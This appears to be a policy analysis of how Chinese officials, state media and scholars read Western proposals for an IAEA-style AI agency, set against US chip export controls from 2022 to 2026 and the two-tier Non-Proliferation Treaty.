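# Chinese readings of Western proposals for an international AI agency as technology containment

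## The agency proposals, the chip controls and the Chinese voices

Since 2023, company leaders, researchers and officials, most of them Western, have proposed international bodies or limits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Over the same period, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that such AI runs on. Many Chinese officials, state media and analysts link the two and conclude that Western plans for controlling AI are meant to hold back China's technology, or have that effect, a view this report calls the containment reading.

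Much of the evidence for this reading consists of Chinese responses to chip rules, summits or calls for a slowdown, and these responses never mention an IAEA-style agency. For each statement, it therefore matters who made it, when, and what they were responding to.

### What the IAEA does and what an AI version would do

The IAEA was founded in 1957, following a proposal by US President Dwight Eisenhower. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains that the agency's statute gives it two tasks, to promote nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity and to ensure, as far as possible, that nobody diverts it to military ends. For the second task, its inspectors visit power plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons to check that the material there stays out of weapons programmes. The commitments they check come mostly from the Nuclear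 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five of its members, including China, as nuclear powers and classes the rest as non-nuclear. The agency also writes safety standards, runs an emergency centre for nuclear accidents and helps poorer members use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming.

The IAEA has no power to punish. Wasil (2024) describes the case of Iran in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* Inspectors found Iran in breach of the treaty, and the agency reported it to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations followed, and Iran accepted extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States left that deal two years later. An AI agency that copied the IAEA would refer any finding against China to the Security Council, where China has a veto, so it would be a weak tool for containment. The Chinese worry is more reasonable if the penalty is that chip-making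 countries stop supplying China, because China could not veto that.

Wasil notes that proposals for an AI counterpart to the IAEA differ a good deal. Most would create a body that sets safety standards, checks that developers follow them and spreads the benefits of the technology. Some would also have it monitor advanced AI hardware and verify that the chips are used for safe purposes, much as the IAEA monitors uranium.

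Afina and Lewis think the comparison fails here. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is mostly software with countless ordinary uses, and open models are easy to copy and share. The usual answer is that training frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, still takes a great many specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can count. That is a fair answer for training, but it doesn't address models already in circulation. It would also have inspectors monitor the chips whose sale to China the United States restricts.

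### The proposals of 2023 and their successors

The best-known proposal is *Governance of superintelligence*, which OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published on 22 May 2023. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning systems dramatically more capable than even human-level general AI. An international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power ("compute"). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would make the scheme workable. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could follow, before any agency existed.

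In the same post, the founders also suggested that developers could agree, backed by an organisation of this kind, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Retellings often omit this idea. The founders did not want to stop the technology altogether, which they thought would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. They exempted models below the threshold from licences and audits, and left each country to decide what an AI may say. Leaving that decision to each country removes one likely Chinese objection in advance, since Chinese rules for chatbots largely concern political content. The post mentions neither China nor chip exports.

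Three weeks later, on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. According to MalaysiaNow (2023), he called the model "very interesting" and pointed out that only member states could create such a body. On 18 July, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The aviation body sets standards for air travel, while the climate panel assesses research and has no authority over anyone. The common claim that Guterres backed an "IAEA for AI" is therefore a little too strong, although the entity was to "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring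 and governance", which is more than the climate panel does.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024, because the problems were too varied and the politics between the great powers too difficult. It predicts a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly followed the model of the climate panel and created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, neither with any power to inspect.

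Stricter versions nevertheless kept coming, mostly from people who fear that superintelligence is near. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states guard advanced chips roughly as they guard material for nuclear bombs, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, with means of enforcement. Two months later researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and verifies the limits by tracking chips and their use. Altman returned to the IAEA comparison at the AI summit in New Delhi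 in February 2026. The calls for a slowdown later that year, including a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, are similar proposals.

People use "an IAEA for AI" to mean at least four kinds of institution, and a strong Chinese objection to one may not apply to another at all.

The international authority proposed by OpenAI is largely an inspectorate, a body that checks that its members keep rules they have accepted. It would need access to data centres, chip records and perhaps the models themselves, so it is open to the complaint that "monitoring" is a euphemism for spying. But it could inspect only states that let it in, and China could bargain over the terms.

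A licensing body decides in advance who may train or release a model. Altman asked the US Congress for a national one in May 2023, a week before the IAEA post, as Quartz reported. An international one would give a great deal of power to whoever wrote the criteria. The lock-in charge, that a regime would make the present lead of the United States and its allies permanent, is a serious objection to such a body.

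In a supplier cartel, the countries that make a scarce input agree on who can buy it. The nuclear precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004. The clearest AI example is "Chips for Peace", a proposal Wasil describes in which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly set and enforce export controls. Such a group does not need China's consent, and the charge that it is an exclusive club is true almost by definition, whatever its aims.

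Finally, a negotiated slowdown would cap how far or how fast capability may grow. The yearly limit OpenAI proposed is an early example. The main difficulty for China is that if everyone grows at the same permitted rate, whoever was ahead stays ahead. Inspection matters less here. Terms that let the follower catch up would remove the difficulty, but the leader would have to accept them.

Actual proposals combine these approaches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft pairs a slowdown in AI development with an inspectorate. It also gives China a leading role, which makes it hard to describe as an alliance against China.

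### US chip controls from October 2022 to December 2026

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the chip controls their nickname and much of their rationale. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Sullivan said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in fields such as advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first rules followed three weeks later. On 12 October, presenting the new National Security Strategy at Georgetown University, Sullivan used the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would protect few technologies but protect them strictly. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks had already recommended a small yard with a high fence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, as a way to avoid cutting too many ties with China. In April 2023, at the Brookings Institution,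 Sullivan repeated the phrase and denied that the measures were a "technology blockade", as the Chinese government called them. Chinese officials have since used "small yard, high fence" as a name for containment.

The Chinese writers who see technology containment have a case when it comes to the chip controls alone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written for members of Congress, lists keeping the American lead and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities among the purposes of US policy. It also records a military reason for the controls, the concern that Chinese policy deliberately moves commercial advances in chips and AI into the armed forces.

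However, the controls have loosened at times as well as tightened. The table lists the main steps recorded in that report, the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department controls advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the main supplier, answers with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links between chips. | Tighter |
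| October 2023 | A new test, based on total processing performance and performance density, catches the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designs the weaker H20. | Tighter |
| December 2024 | The department adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and puts 140 more Chinese entities on its restricted list. | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sorts the world into three tiers for chip licences, with China in the lowest, and covers the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced closed US models. | Tighter |
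| April–May 2025 | The Trump administration stops H20 sales to China. It also announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule. | Both |
| July–August 2025 | The administration reverses itself on the H20 and approves it, with a comparable AMD chip, in return for 15% of the proceeds. | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | President Trump allows sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 for a 25% payment. Case-by-case review replaces a presumption of denial on 15 January. | Looser |
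| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. | Tighter |

Two of the relaxations were abrupt. The halt to H20 sales was reversed after only three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H200 decision came after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports Trump saying that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not of Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced line. Because the White House can trade the controls away like this, they look less like a fixed plan to shut China out than many Chinese accounts suppose, and China has little reason to rely on any American promise of supply.

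Permission to sell did not quickly lead to sales. In late February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had licences for many Chinese customers and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had US approval to buy the chips, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not delivered any.

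By then the obstacle to sales was largely the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said in May that the Chinese government was not letting its companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry. Lutnick had an interest in saying so, but events that summer fit his claim. Goel (2026), in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, reported that in August the Chinese authorities let small batches into the mainland while about 500,000 chips sat in Nvidia's stock. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* adds that the government told companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border, to protect Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

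Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter, but then stopped even that trade, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Those sales were about 2% of the quarter's revenue, which Wraight (2026) puts at $115.8 billion in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*. The company expects no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in the following quarter.

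The rule of November 2026 closed another route to advanced chips for Chinese companies, which had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presents the measure as a way to stop these companies from getting round the limits on shipments. As Morrison Foerster explain, suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November for chips that they know will go to a data centre serving companies with headquarters in China above a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which about 760 H200 chips reach at roughly 15,800 units each, a small number for a company that trains large models. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil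 and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers, because the department fears that chips leak to China from there.

Morrison Foerster sees a long but uneven trend towards tighter control since 2022. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, describes the same trend, with controls spreading from chips to chip-making machines to cloud services. For some weeks in 2026, the restrictions also covered foreign use of Anthropic's most advanced models. At the start of December 2026, a Chinese company could in principle still get a licensed H200, but Nvidia was shipping no Hopper chips to China. Chips above the H200's level still faced a presumption of denial.

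### How much weight a Chinese source can bear

Chinese commenters on the agency proposals and the chip controls range from the president to newspaper columnists, and foreign writers sometimes quote them as though they were a single source.

Speeches by Xi Jinping and other top leaders carry the most authority. Lower officials repeat the wording and don't contradict it in public, so these speeches are the best available evidence of a settled official position. They are poor evidence on details, because top leaders seldom discuss a specific Western proposal by name. The Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, which Xi announced at a forum on China's Belt and Road programme in October 2023, is a statement of principles.

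Government documents come next. These include the text of that initiative, position papers for the United Nations, and plans of the State Council, China's cabinet. Several ministries have usually helped write them, which makes them a more reliable guide to policy than a remark at a press conference but also makes their language general. If a document does not mention an inspection agency, readers cannot tell whether the government opposes one or has not decided.

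Spokespersons for the foreign and commerce ministries speak for the government, mostly from prepared lines and in reply to journalists. Their answers are good evidence of what the government wanted to say about a particular event that day. But a reply about a chip rule does not establish the government's position on an AI inspectorate, and a harsh reply is weak evidence of what Chinese diplomats would accept in a negotiation.

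Xinhua is the state news agency, and *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Both publish material of varying authority. A *People's Daily* commentary under the pen name Zhong Sheng gives an approved view of foreign affairs, whereas an outside professor's article in the same paper gives the professor's view, within limits the editors set. Ordinary news reports carry the least authority but can still be informative. Xinhua's dispatch on Guterres's remarks of June 2023, which appeared as China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023), opens by stating plainly that the Secretary-General supported a watchdog akin to the IAEA, then quotes him. It seems that the nuclear comparison alone did not prompt a charge of containment at that date, though one wire story can't show that the government liked the idea.

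*Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid in the *People's Daily* group, often goes further than the foreign ministry would and supplies some of the most quotable versions of the containment reading. Its editorials show which arguments the authorities are content to see in print, but not that the government holds them, let alone acts on them.

It is harder to tell whether think tanks with state ties speak for the government. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations has links to the Ministry of State Security, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology works under the industry ministry. Their papers give the reasoning that spokespersons leave out, but their researchers disagree with one another. A suggestion in one of these papers may be a government attempt to test reactions or only the writer's own opinion, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

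Independent commentators (university scholars, company researchers and columnists) speak for themselves but write under censorship, so a lack of open dissent on a sensitive point proves little. Their writing can still show the range of permitted opinion. Wasil quotes a joint statement in which Chinese and Western scientists recall that coordination during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and call for similar coordination on AI. The Chinese signatories evidently do not see every appeal to the nuclear precedent as a trap, though their signatures do not commit anyone in the government.

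## How Chinese statements link chip controls to AI governance

Chinese officials complain about chip controls far more often than about proposals for an AI agency. It takes an argument to get from one to the other, and no official seems to have set it out in full. Pieced together from speeches, state media and think-tank papers, it runs roughly like this:

1. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and gives national security as the reason.
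2. It understands national security so broadly that the restrictions hit ordinary commercial and scientific work as well as weapons.
3. The same governments and companies now propose worldwide limits on AI and give safety as the reason.
4. People who have used a protective reason to cover a competitive aim are likely to do so again.
5. Other countries should therefore judge the proposed limits by the record of the controls.

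The United States restricts chips in the name of security. The Chinese complaint that its controls are too broad is largely fair, because an advanced AI chip can serve a hospital or a translation service as well as an army. American officials answer that they cannot narrow the controls while Chinese policy moves commercial advances into the armed forces. That is a reasonable defence, but in making it they concede that the controls also hold back ordinary development.

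The claim that the same people are behind both chip controls and the proposals for an international AI agency is weaker, since the UN Secretary-General has supported such an agency but has no role in making or licensing chips. The argument relies mainly on the assumption, which Chinese writers usually leave unstated, that a pretext used to justify chip controls will be used again to justify AI governance.

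The argument also sounds more natural in Chinese than in English. English speakers justify chip controls by "security" and AI limits by "safety", which suggest different concerns. The Oxford researcher Sihao Huang points out in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that Mandarin has one word for both, *anquan*. A Chinese reader therefore sees both policies justified by the same word.

### Motive and effect

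The containment reading can mean that the proposals are intended to hold back Chinese technology or that they would have that effect, and Chinese statements often shift between the two claims within a sentence.

Establishing a motive requires evidence of what a proposal's sponsors want. Their stated aims are some evidence and their internal papers would be stronger, but the best evidence is how they behave when safety and advantage conflict, such as whether they would accept limits on their own companies or sell chips to a China that let inspectors in. Whatever the sponsors want, a claim about effect depends on the terms of the regime, each country's position when it starts, and some estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

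There is good evidence that American officials meant the chip controls at least partly to slow China down. Sullivan spoke openly in 2022 of keeping a large lead. In *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, Hmaidi and Chang say the January 2025 rule was meant to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military and to secure American leadership.

It is harder to show that the controls worked. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls steadily tightened. The gap might have closed faster without them, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek still relied on American-made chips in early 2025, according to Hmaidi and Chang. Even if the controls failed, the United States may still have intended them to hold China back.

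An IAEA-style agency for AI has no track record, so claims about its effect have to rest on draft proposals. Those claims could still be right, because a limit on AI development could hold China back even if its designers wished China well.

### The official texts from 2021 to 2026

The complaint predates the first AI chip rules by nine months. In *China's Export Controls*, published on 29 December 2021, the State Council Information Office declared that no country should hold others to a different standard on nonproliferation from its own, or misuse "multilateral mechanisms related to export controls" to discriminate against other countries and shut them out. The office based this on treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which it reads as giving every country a right to peaceful use of the technologies those treaties control.

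*China hits back at 'double standards' amid US tech war*, by Wang and Lau, reported that the Biden administration had blacklisted 12 more Chinese firms, some of them in quantum computing and semiconductors. A month later, in a dispute over the blacklists, China's commerce ministry complained that individual countries had "generalised national security" to suppress others. The phrase is probably a literal translation of the Chinese expression that official translators now render as "overstretching" national security, which became the standard complaint about AI controls.

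The white paper expresses the clearest official suspicion of nonproliferation bodies themselves, since the "multilateral mechanisms" it refers to are groups of states that agree on what to withhold from others. But the office also called export controls "a standard international practice" and said that China's own nuclear exports must be under IAEA supervision. It objected to selective use of such tools, and evidently trusted the IAEA enough to rely on it.

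China brought the charge into AI policy a year later. On 16 November 2022, less than six weeks after the first AI chip rules, it submitted a paper on AI ethics to a meeting of states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to Wang (2022) in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*. Most of the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) concerns matters such as biased data and developers' duties. In a clause near the end, China asks governments to oppose "exclusive groups and malicious obstruction of other countries’ technological development". The word "malicious" makes this a claim about motive, though the paper names no country and offers no evidence. The paper ends by calling for an international agreement on AI ethics.

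Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, made the same complaint at the Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July 2023. Guterres had just named the IAEA as one of three models for a new UN body, so Zhang could have used the speech to call such an agency a trap. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), he instead thanked Guterres and said that many of his proposals "deserve our study".

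Later, in a passage about fair access for developing countries, Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing others' technological development. China's own English text, reproduced in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), has the singular "a certain developed country". Zhang spoke in Chinese, which does not usually mark nouns as singular or plural, so the translators probably had to choose. The singular can only mean the United States, while the plural could also include Japan and the Netherlands, which were then introducing their own controls on chip-making machines.

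Huang takes the passage to refer to American chip controls, which is surely right, because no AI agency with the power to obstruct anyone existed yet. In a separate passage on safety, Zhang asked for AI systems to be evaluated throughout their life cycle and for humans to keep the ability to "press the pause button at critical moments". An inspectorate could help with both.

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its chip rules. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) presented the initiative as a contrast to an American "blockade". A government needs more than a day to write and clear such a statement, so China may well have been replying to the 2022 rules rather than the new ones. Huang also notes that the British AI safety summit took place two weeks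 later.

China's position combines opposition to technology restrictions with support for international AI governance, and the *Global AI Governance Initiative* contains both. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that plainly covers the chip controls. The initiative asks for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and its last sentence supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI".

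The text's support for discussions at the United Nations suggests that the Chinese government does not see every international AI body as a device for containment. Supporting discussions does not commit anyone to an inspectorate, and developing countries have far more say at the United Nations than in the Group of Seven (G7), the club of rich democracies. The text is therefore compatible with deep suspicion of any body that the United States and its allies design, though not with a blanket refusal of international bodies.

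Chinese officials came closer to linking chip controls to AI rules in December 2024, when Fu Cong, Zhang's successor, addressed the Security Council. According to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024), Fu opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and then objected to imposing rules on others. He did not, however, describe the rules as a further barrier or name any proposed agency.

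The strongest official statement came on 14 January 2025, the day after the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule. When a China News Service reporter asked about the rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and splitting the world "into tiers" to keep its supremacy. He said the "real purpose" was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own scientific progress (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*).

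Guo was right about the tiers. Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025), drawing on Reuters, describes a rule that capped chip exports to most countries, let the closest allies buy freely and kept a block on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The claim that the rule was meant to deprive developing countries of progress goes further than these facts support, since most of those countries would still have received chips under the quota. The accusation is more plausible for China, which the rule shut out.

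In this case, the United States itself linked chips to AI governance. A Biden administration rule tried to use chip sales to determine how AI would spread and on what security terms, as the title of the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) suggests. Chinese readers could cite the rule as evidence that Americans saw governance and export control as parts of one policy. However, it was solely an American regulation, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

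Guo then listed China's own contributions to AI governance. A week later, at Davos, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang offered to discuss "robust rules" for AI under the United Nations, so the anger over chips had not become opposition to international rules in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his speech.

Xi is the most senior figure to have made this complaint. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, a speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) urged countries to resist "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and objected to states that put their own security ahead of everyone else's. He did not name the states, and the speech mentions neither chips nor an IAEA-style agency. In *China's Xi calls for more global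 efforts to guide AI*, the Associated Press reporters Ng and Chan (2026) connected the remark to American technology curbs and called it a longstanding complaint. This is a fair reading, since Guo used the same phrase as Xi.

Xi called for laws, "technological monitoring" and early-warning systems to keep AI under human control before adding that countries should not overstretch security. This order suggests that he wanted to limit how governments use the language of risk, though he had just used it himself. He did not say that the monitoring should be international, but he asked for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date".

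The speeches present the two ideas side by side, so readers can quote only the one they were looking for, but neither selection alone represents the speeches. MIRI, which wants an international agreement, quotes Xi on monitoring and human control but stops one sentence before his complaint about security. Its extract from Zhang's speech includes the runaway horse but leaves out the exclusive clubs. The Ng and Chan report leads with the complaint and omits the call for monitoring.

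### How commentators get from chips to governance

None of these official texts mentions an IAEA-style agency, so none rejects one as containment. The foreign ministry's arms control department lists five more AI documents from 2024 and 2025 on its page *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, and one of those, or a less prominent remark, could contain a rejection. But a rejection would most likely appear in the Security Council speech or the 2023 initiative, and both suggest openness to the idea.

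Commentators speak more freely than officials. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN around the time of the Shanghai conference, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2026) lists export controls on advanced chips among the barriers that create new digital divides. Xiao also credits the 2023 initiative with recognising that AI governance should not become "an instrument for technological containment". The initiative contains no such sentence. It objects to exclusive groups and to interference with supply chains, and Xiao's paraphrase makes the link from chips to governance by turning these objections into a warning about governance itself.

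Xiao does not oppose international control, and acknowledges in the same article that every country has legitimate security concerns. MIRI also cites an April 2025 essay in which Xiao argued that the United States and China should rebuild trust to address existential risks from AI.

The state-run Global Times had made a similar connection in October 2023. Its report on the initiative discussed the tightened chip rules alongside Western efforts to write rules for AI, which unnamed experts thought were mostly meant to protect Western interests. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told the paper that countries that lag behind in AI should help set the rules and not be "forced to abide by rules set by others". The report treats denying chips and writing rules as two forms of the same behaviour, but does not show that the same officials were responsible for both or had coordinated them.

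Two think-tank papers explain in more detail how control of hardware could become control of rules. A research team at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) wrote about the end of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. CICIR's *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025) describes a two-part American strategy of spreading American technology as widely as possible and cutting off the flow of Chinese technology. According to the paper, the second part is also meant to suppress China's "discourse power", roughly its ability to shape debate and standards. On this account the controls weaken China's voice in governance, which nearly reverses the claim that governance proposals weaken China's technology.

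Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a US programme to sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. It describes the United States as tightening access to advanced chips while exporting its own infrastructure and "even security standards". This would spread American standards widely without a treaty. The concern is sensible, but it is about a trade programme and has little to do with an agency that would include China as a member.

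CICIR also predicted that export controls on China would only tighten under Trump. Within eight months, the United States had proved this wrong by deciding to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 and then its H200. These events better fit a looser version of the containment reading, in which American officials want to stay ahead but disagree about how, and will make large concessions for money.

The fullest Chinese discussion of an IAEA for AI, by two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does not allege containment. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025) mention Guterres's call for an agency like the IAEA and reject the nuclear model on its merits. They compare AI to solar power, which spreads through many small users, and contrast both with nuclear technology, which was developed in secret laboratories under central control. Regulators know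 what the danger of nuclear material is, even if they may not know where the material is, but nobody can say in advance what dangers AI will pose. Inspectors working under a system designed for the nuclear problem would therefore often not know what to look for.

Su and Jia argue that strict controls modelled on those for nuclear weapons would make AI less open and so widen the divide between countries that have the technology and countries that lack it. They also think that the nuclear comparison encourages governments to treat AI as a security matter, which strengthens the case against open-source models. This resembles the official complaint about overstretched security, but it is a claim about effects and does not depend on there being an American plot. They still want global cooperation on AI safety to go ahead in some other form.

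They say Guterres borrowed the idea from the American strategists Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, but they don't present this as evidence of a containment motive, as an author looking for such evidence would have. The attribution is also wrong, since the Kissinger and Allison essay they cite appeared in October 2023, three months after Guterres spoke.

Only two of these people discuss an inspection agency, and neither alleges containment, though others come close to doing so. Readers mostly piece together the full argument, which runs from chip controls to an IAEA for AI as a tool against China, from these separate statements.

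### What the controls can show about a proposal

The argument may still be right, but chip controls are weak evidence for it. An American government would restrict chips if it wanted to contain China, but also if it sincerely feared what a rival's army could do with AI. The controls are even weaker evidence of the motives behind a safety regime proposed by anyone else.

Guterres's proposal is the clearest example. He had no part in the chip rules, and only member states could create the agency he proposed, so American export policy is almost no evidence of why he proposed it. That policy could still matter if the United States came to dominate the agency, but the argument would then be about the agency's voting rules and staff.

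Company proposals are easier to read as containment. OpenAI's founders did not mention China or chips in their 2023 post. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that three years later Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, supported a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. Lehane saw an opportunity for the United States to use its lead in AI to create one. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what would happen to such a body if the United States lost its lead, and whether the United States would allow that to happen. Still, a plan to contain China would not normally include it as a member.

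The inference is strongest against Anthropic, which has campaigned for both limits on AI development and controls on chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a September 2026 essay to ask the industry to slow down and the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making machines.

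Even so, pairing chip controls with AI governance does not show what motivates a proposal's sponsors. Someone afraid of advanced AI might want the most cautious developers to slow down and everyone else to have fewer chips. An offer of chips in return for limits that inspectors could verify would help distinguish fear from rivalry. A sponsor who cared mainly about safety should be willing at least to discuss such an offer, while one who wanted to keep chips from China whatever limits it accepted would be defending a technological lead.

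The chip controls are much better evidence about trust. Any serious agreement would require China to give something up early, such as secrecy about its data centres or freedom to train the largest models, in return for later benefits. A Chinese negotiator who had followed the changes in the chip rules, whatever the motive for each, would want the chips delivered before inspections began.

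## Why a nonproliferation regime is expected to fix the present ranking

The plainest official wording of the lock-in charge is in the Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"*, issued in October 2024 to seek votes for a draft resolution at the United Nations. The ministry wrote that "a certain country" refuses few export licence applications, but that most of the refusals hit developing countries and "lock them at the low end of the international division of labor system". The paper never mentions AI, but it is easy to extend to AI the fear that whoever is ahead when the rules arrive can use them to stay ahead.

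The obvious model for this fear is the nuclear order, in which a treaty sorts countries into two ranks and groups of sellers then agree on what the lower rank can buy.

### The treaty's two tiers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives the status of nuclear-weapon state to any member that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and accepts inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

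The treaty's cut-off date makes the ranking permanent. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The non-nuclear states' promise takes effect at once and inspectors check it, while the promise to disarm has no deadline. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. Anyone who expects an AI regime to preserve the lead of the countries that design it can point to this history.

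The Chinese government once made the same charge against the treaty. In the 1960s it denounced the treaty as an attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to keep a nuclear monopoly, although China's own nuclear test in October 1964 had put it in the upper tier. It joined in 1992 and has defended the treaty since. For the treaty's eleventh review conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted a national report in a format that the five nuclear-weapon states had agreed among themselves in 2013. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the head of the ministry's arms control department, called the treaty the "cornerstone" of nuclear nonproliferation in a speech to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). China evidently accepts a two-tier regime when it is in the upper tier.

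The main question is therefore where China would stand in an AI version, and the nuclear precedent suggests an answer that few Chinese commentators discuss. If diplomats drew the line by capability at the end of 2026, the United States and China would almost certainly both be above it, and India and Brazil would have more reason to complain than China. The treaty also does not preserve the order among the five recognized nuclear powers, because it caps none of their arsenals. China's has grown quickly in recent years, while the American one is a fraction of its Cold War size. A faithful copy for AI would separate the leaders from everyone else and leave China free to overtake the United States.

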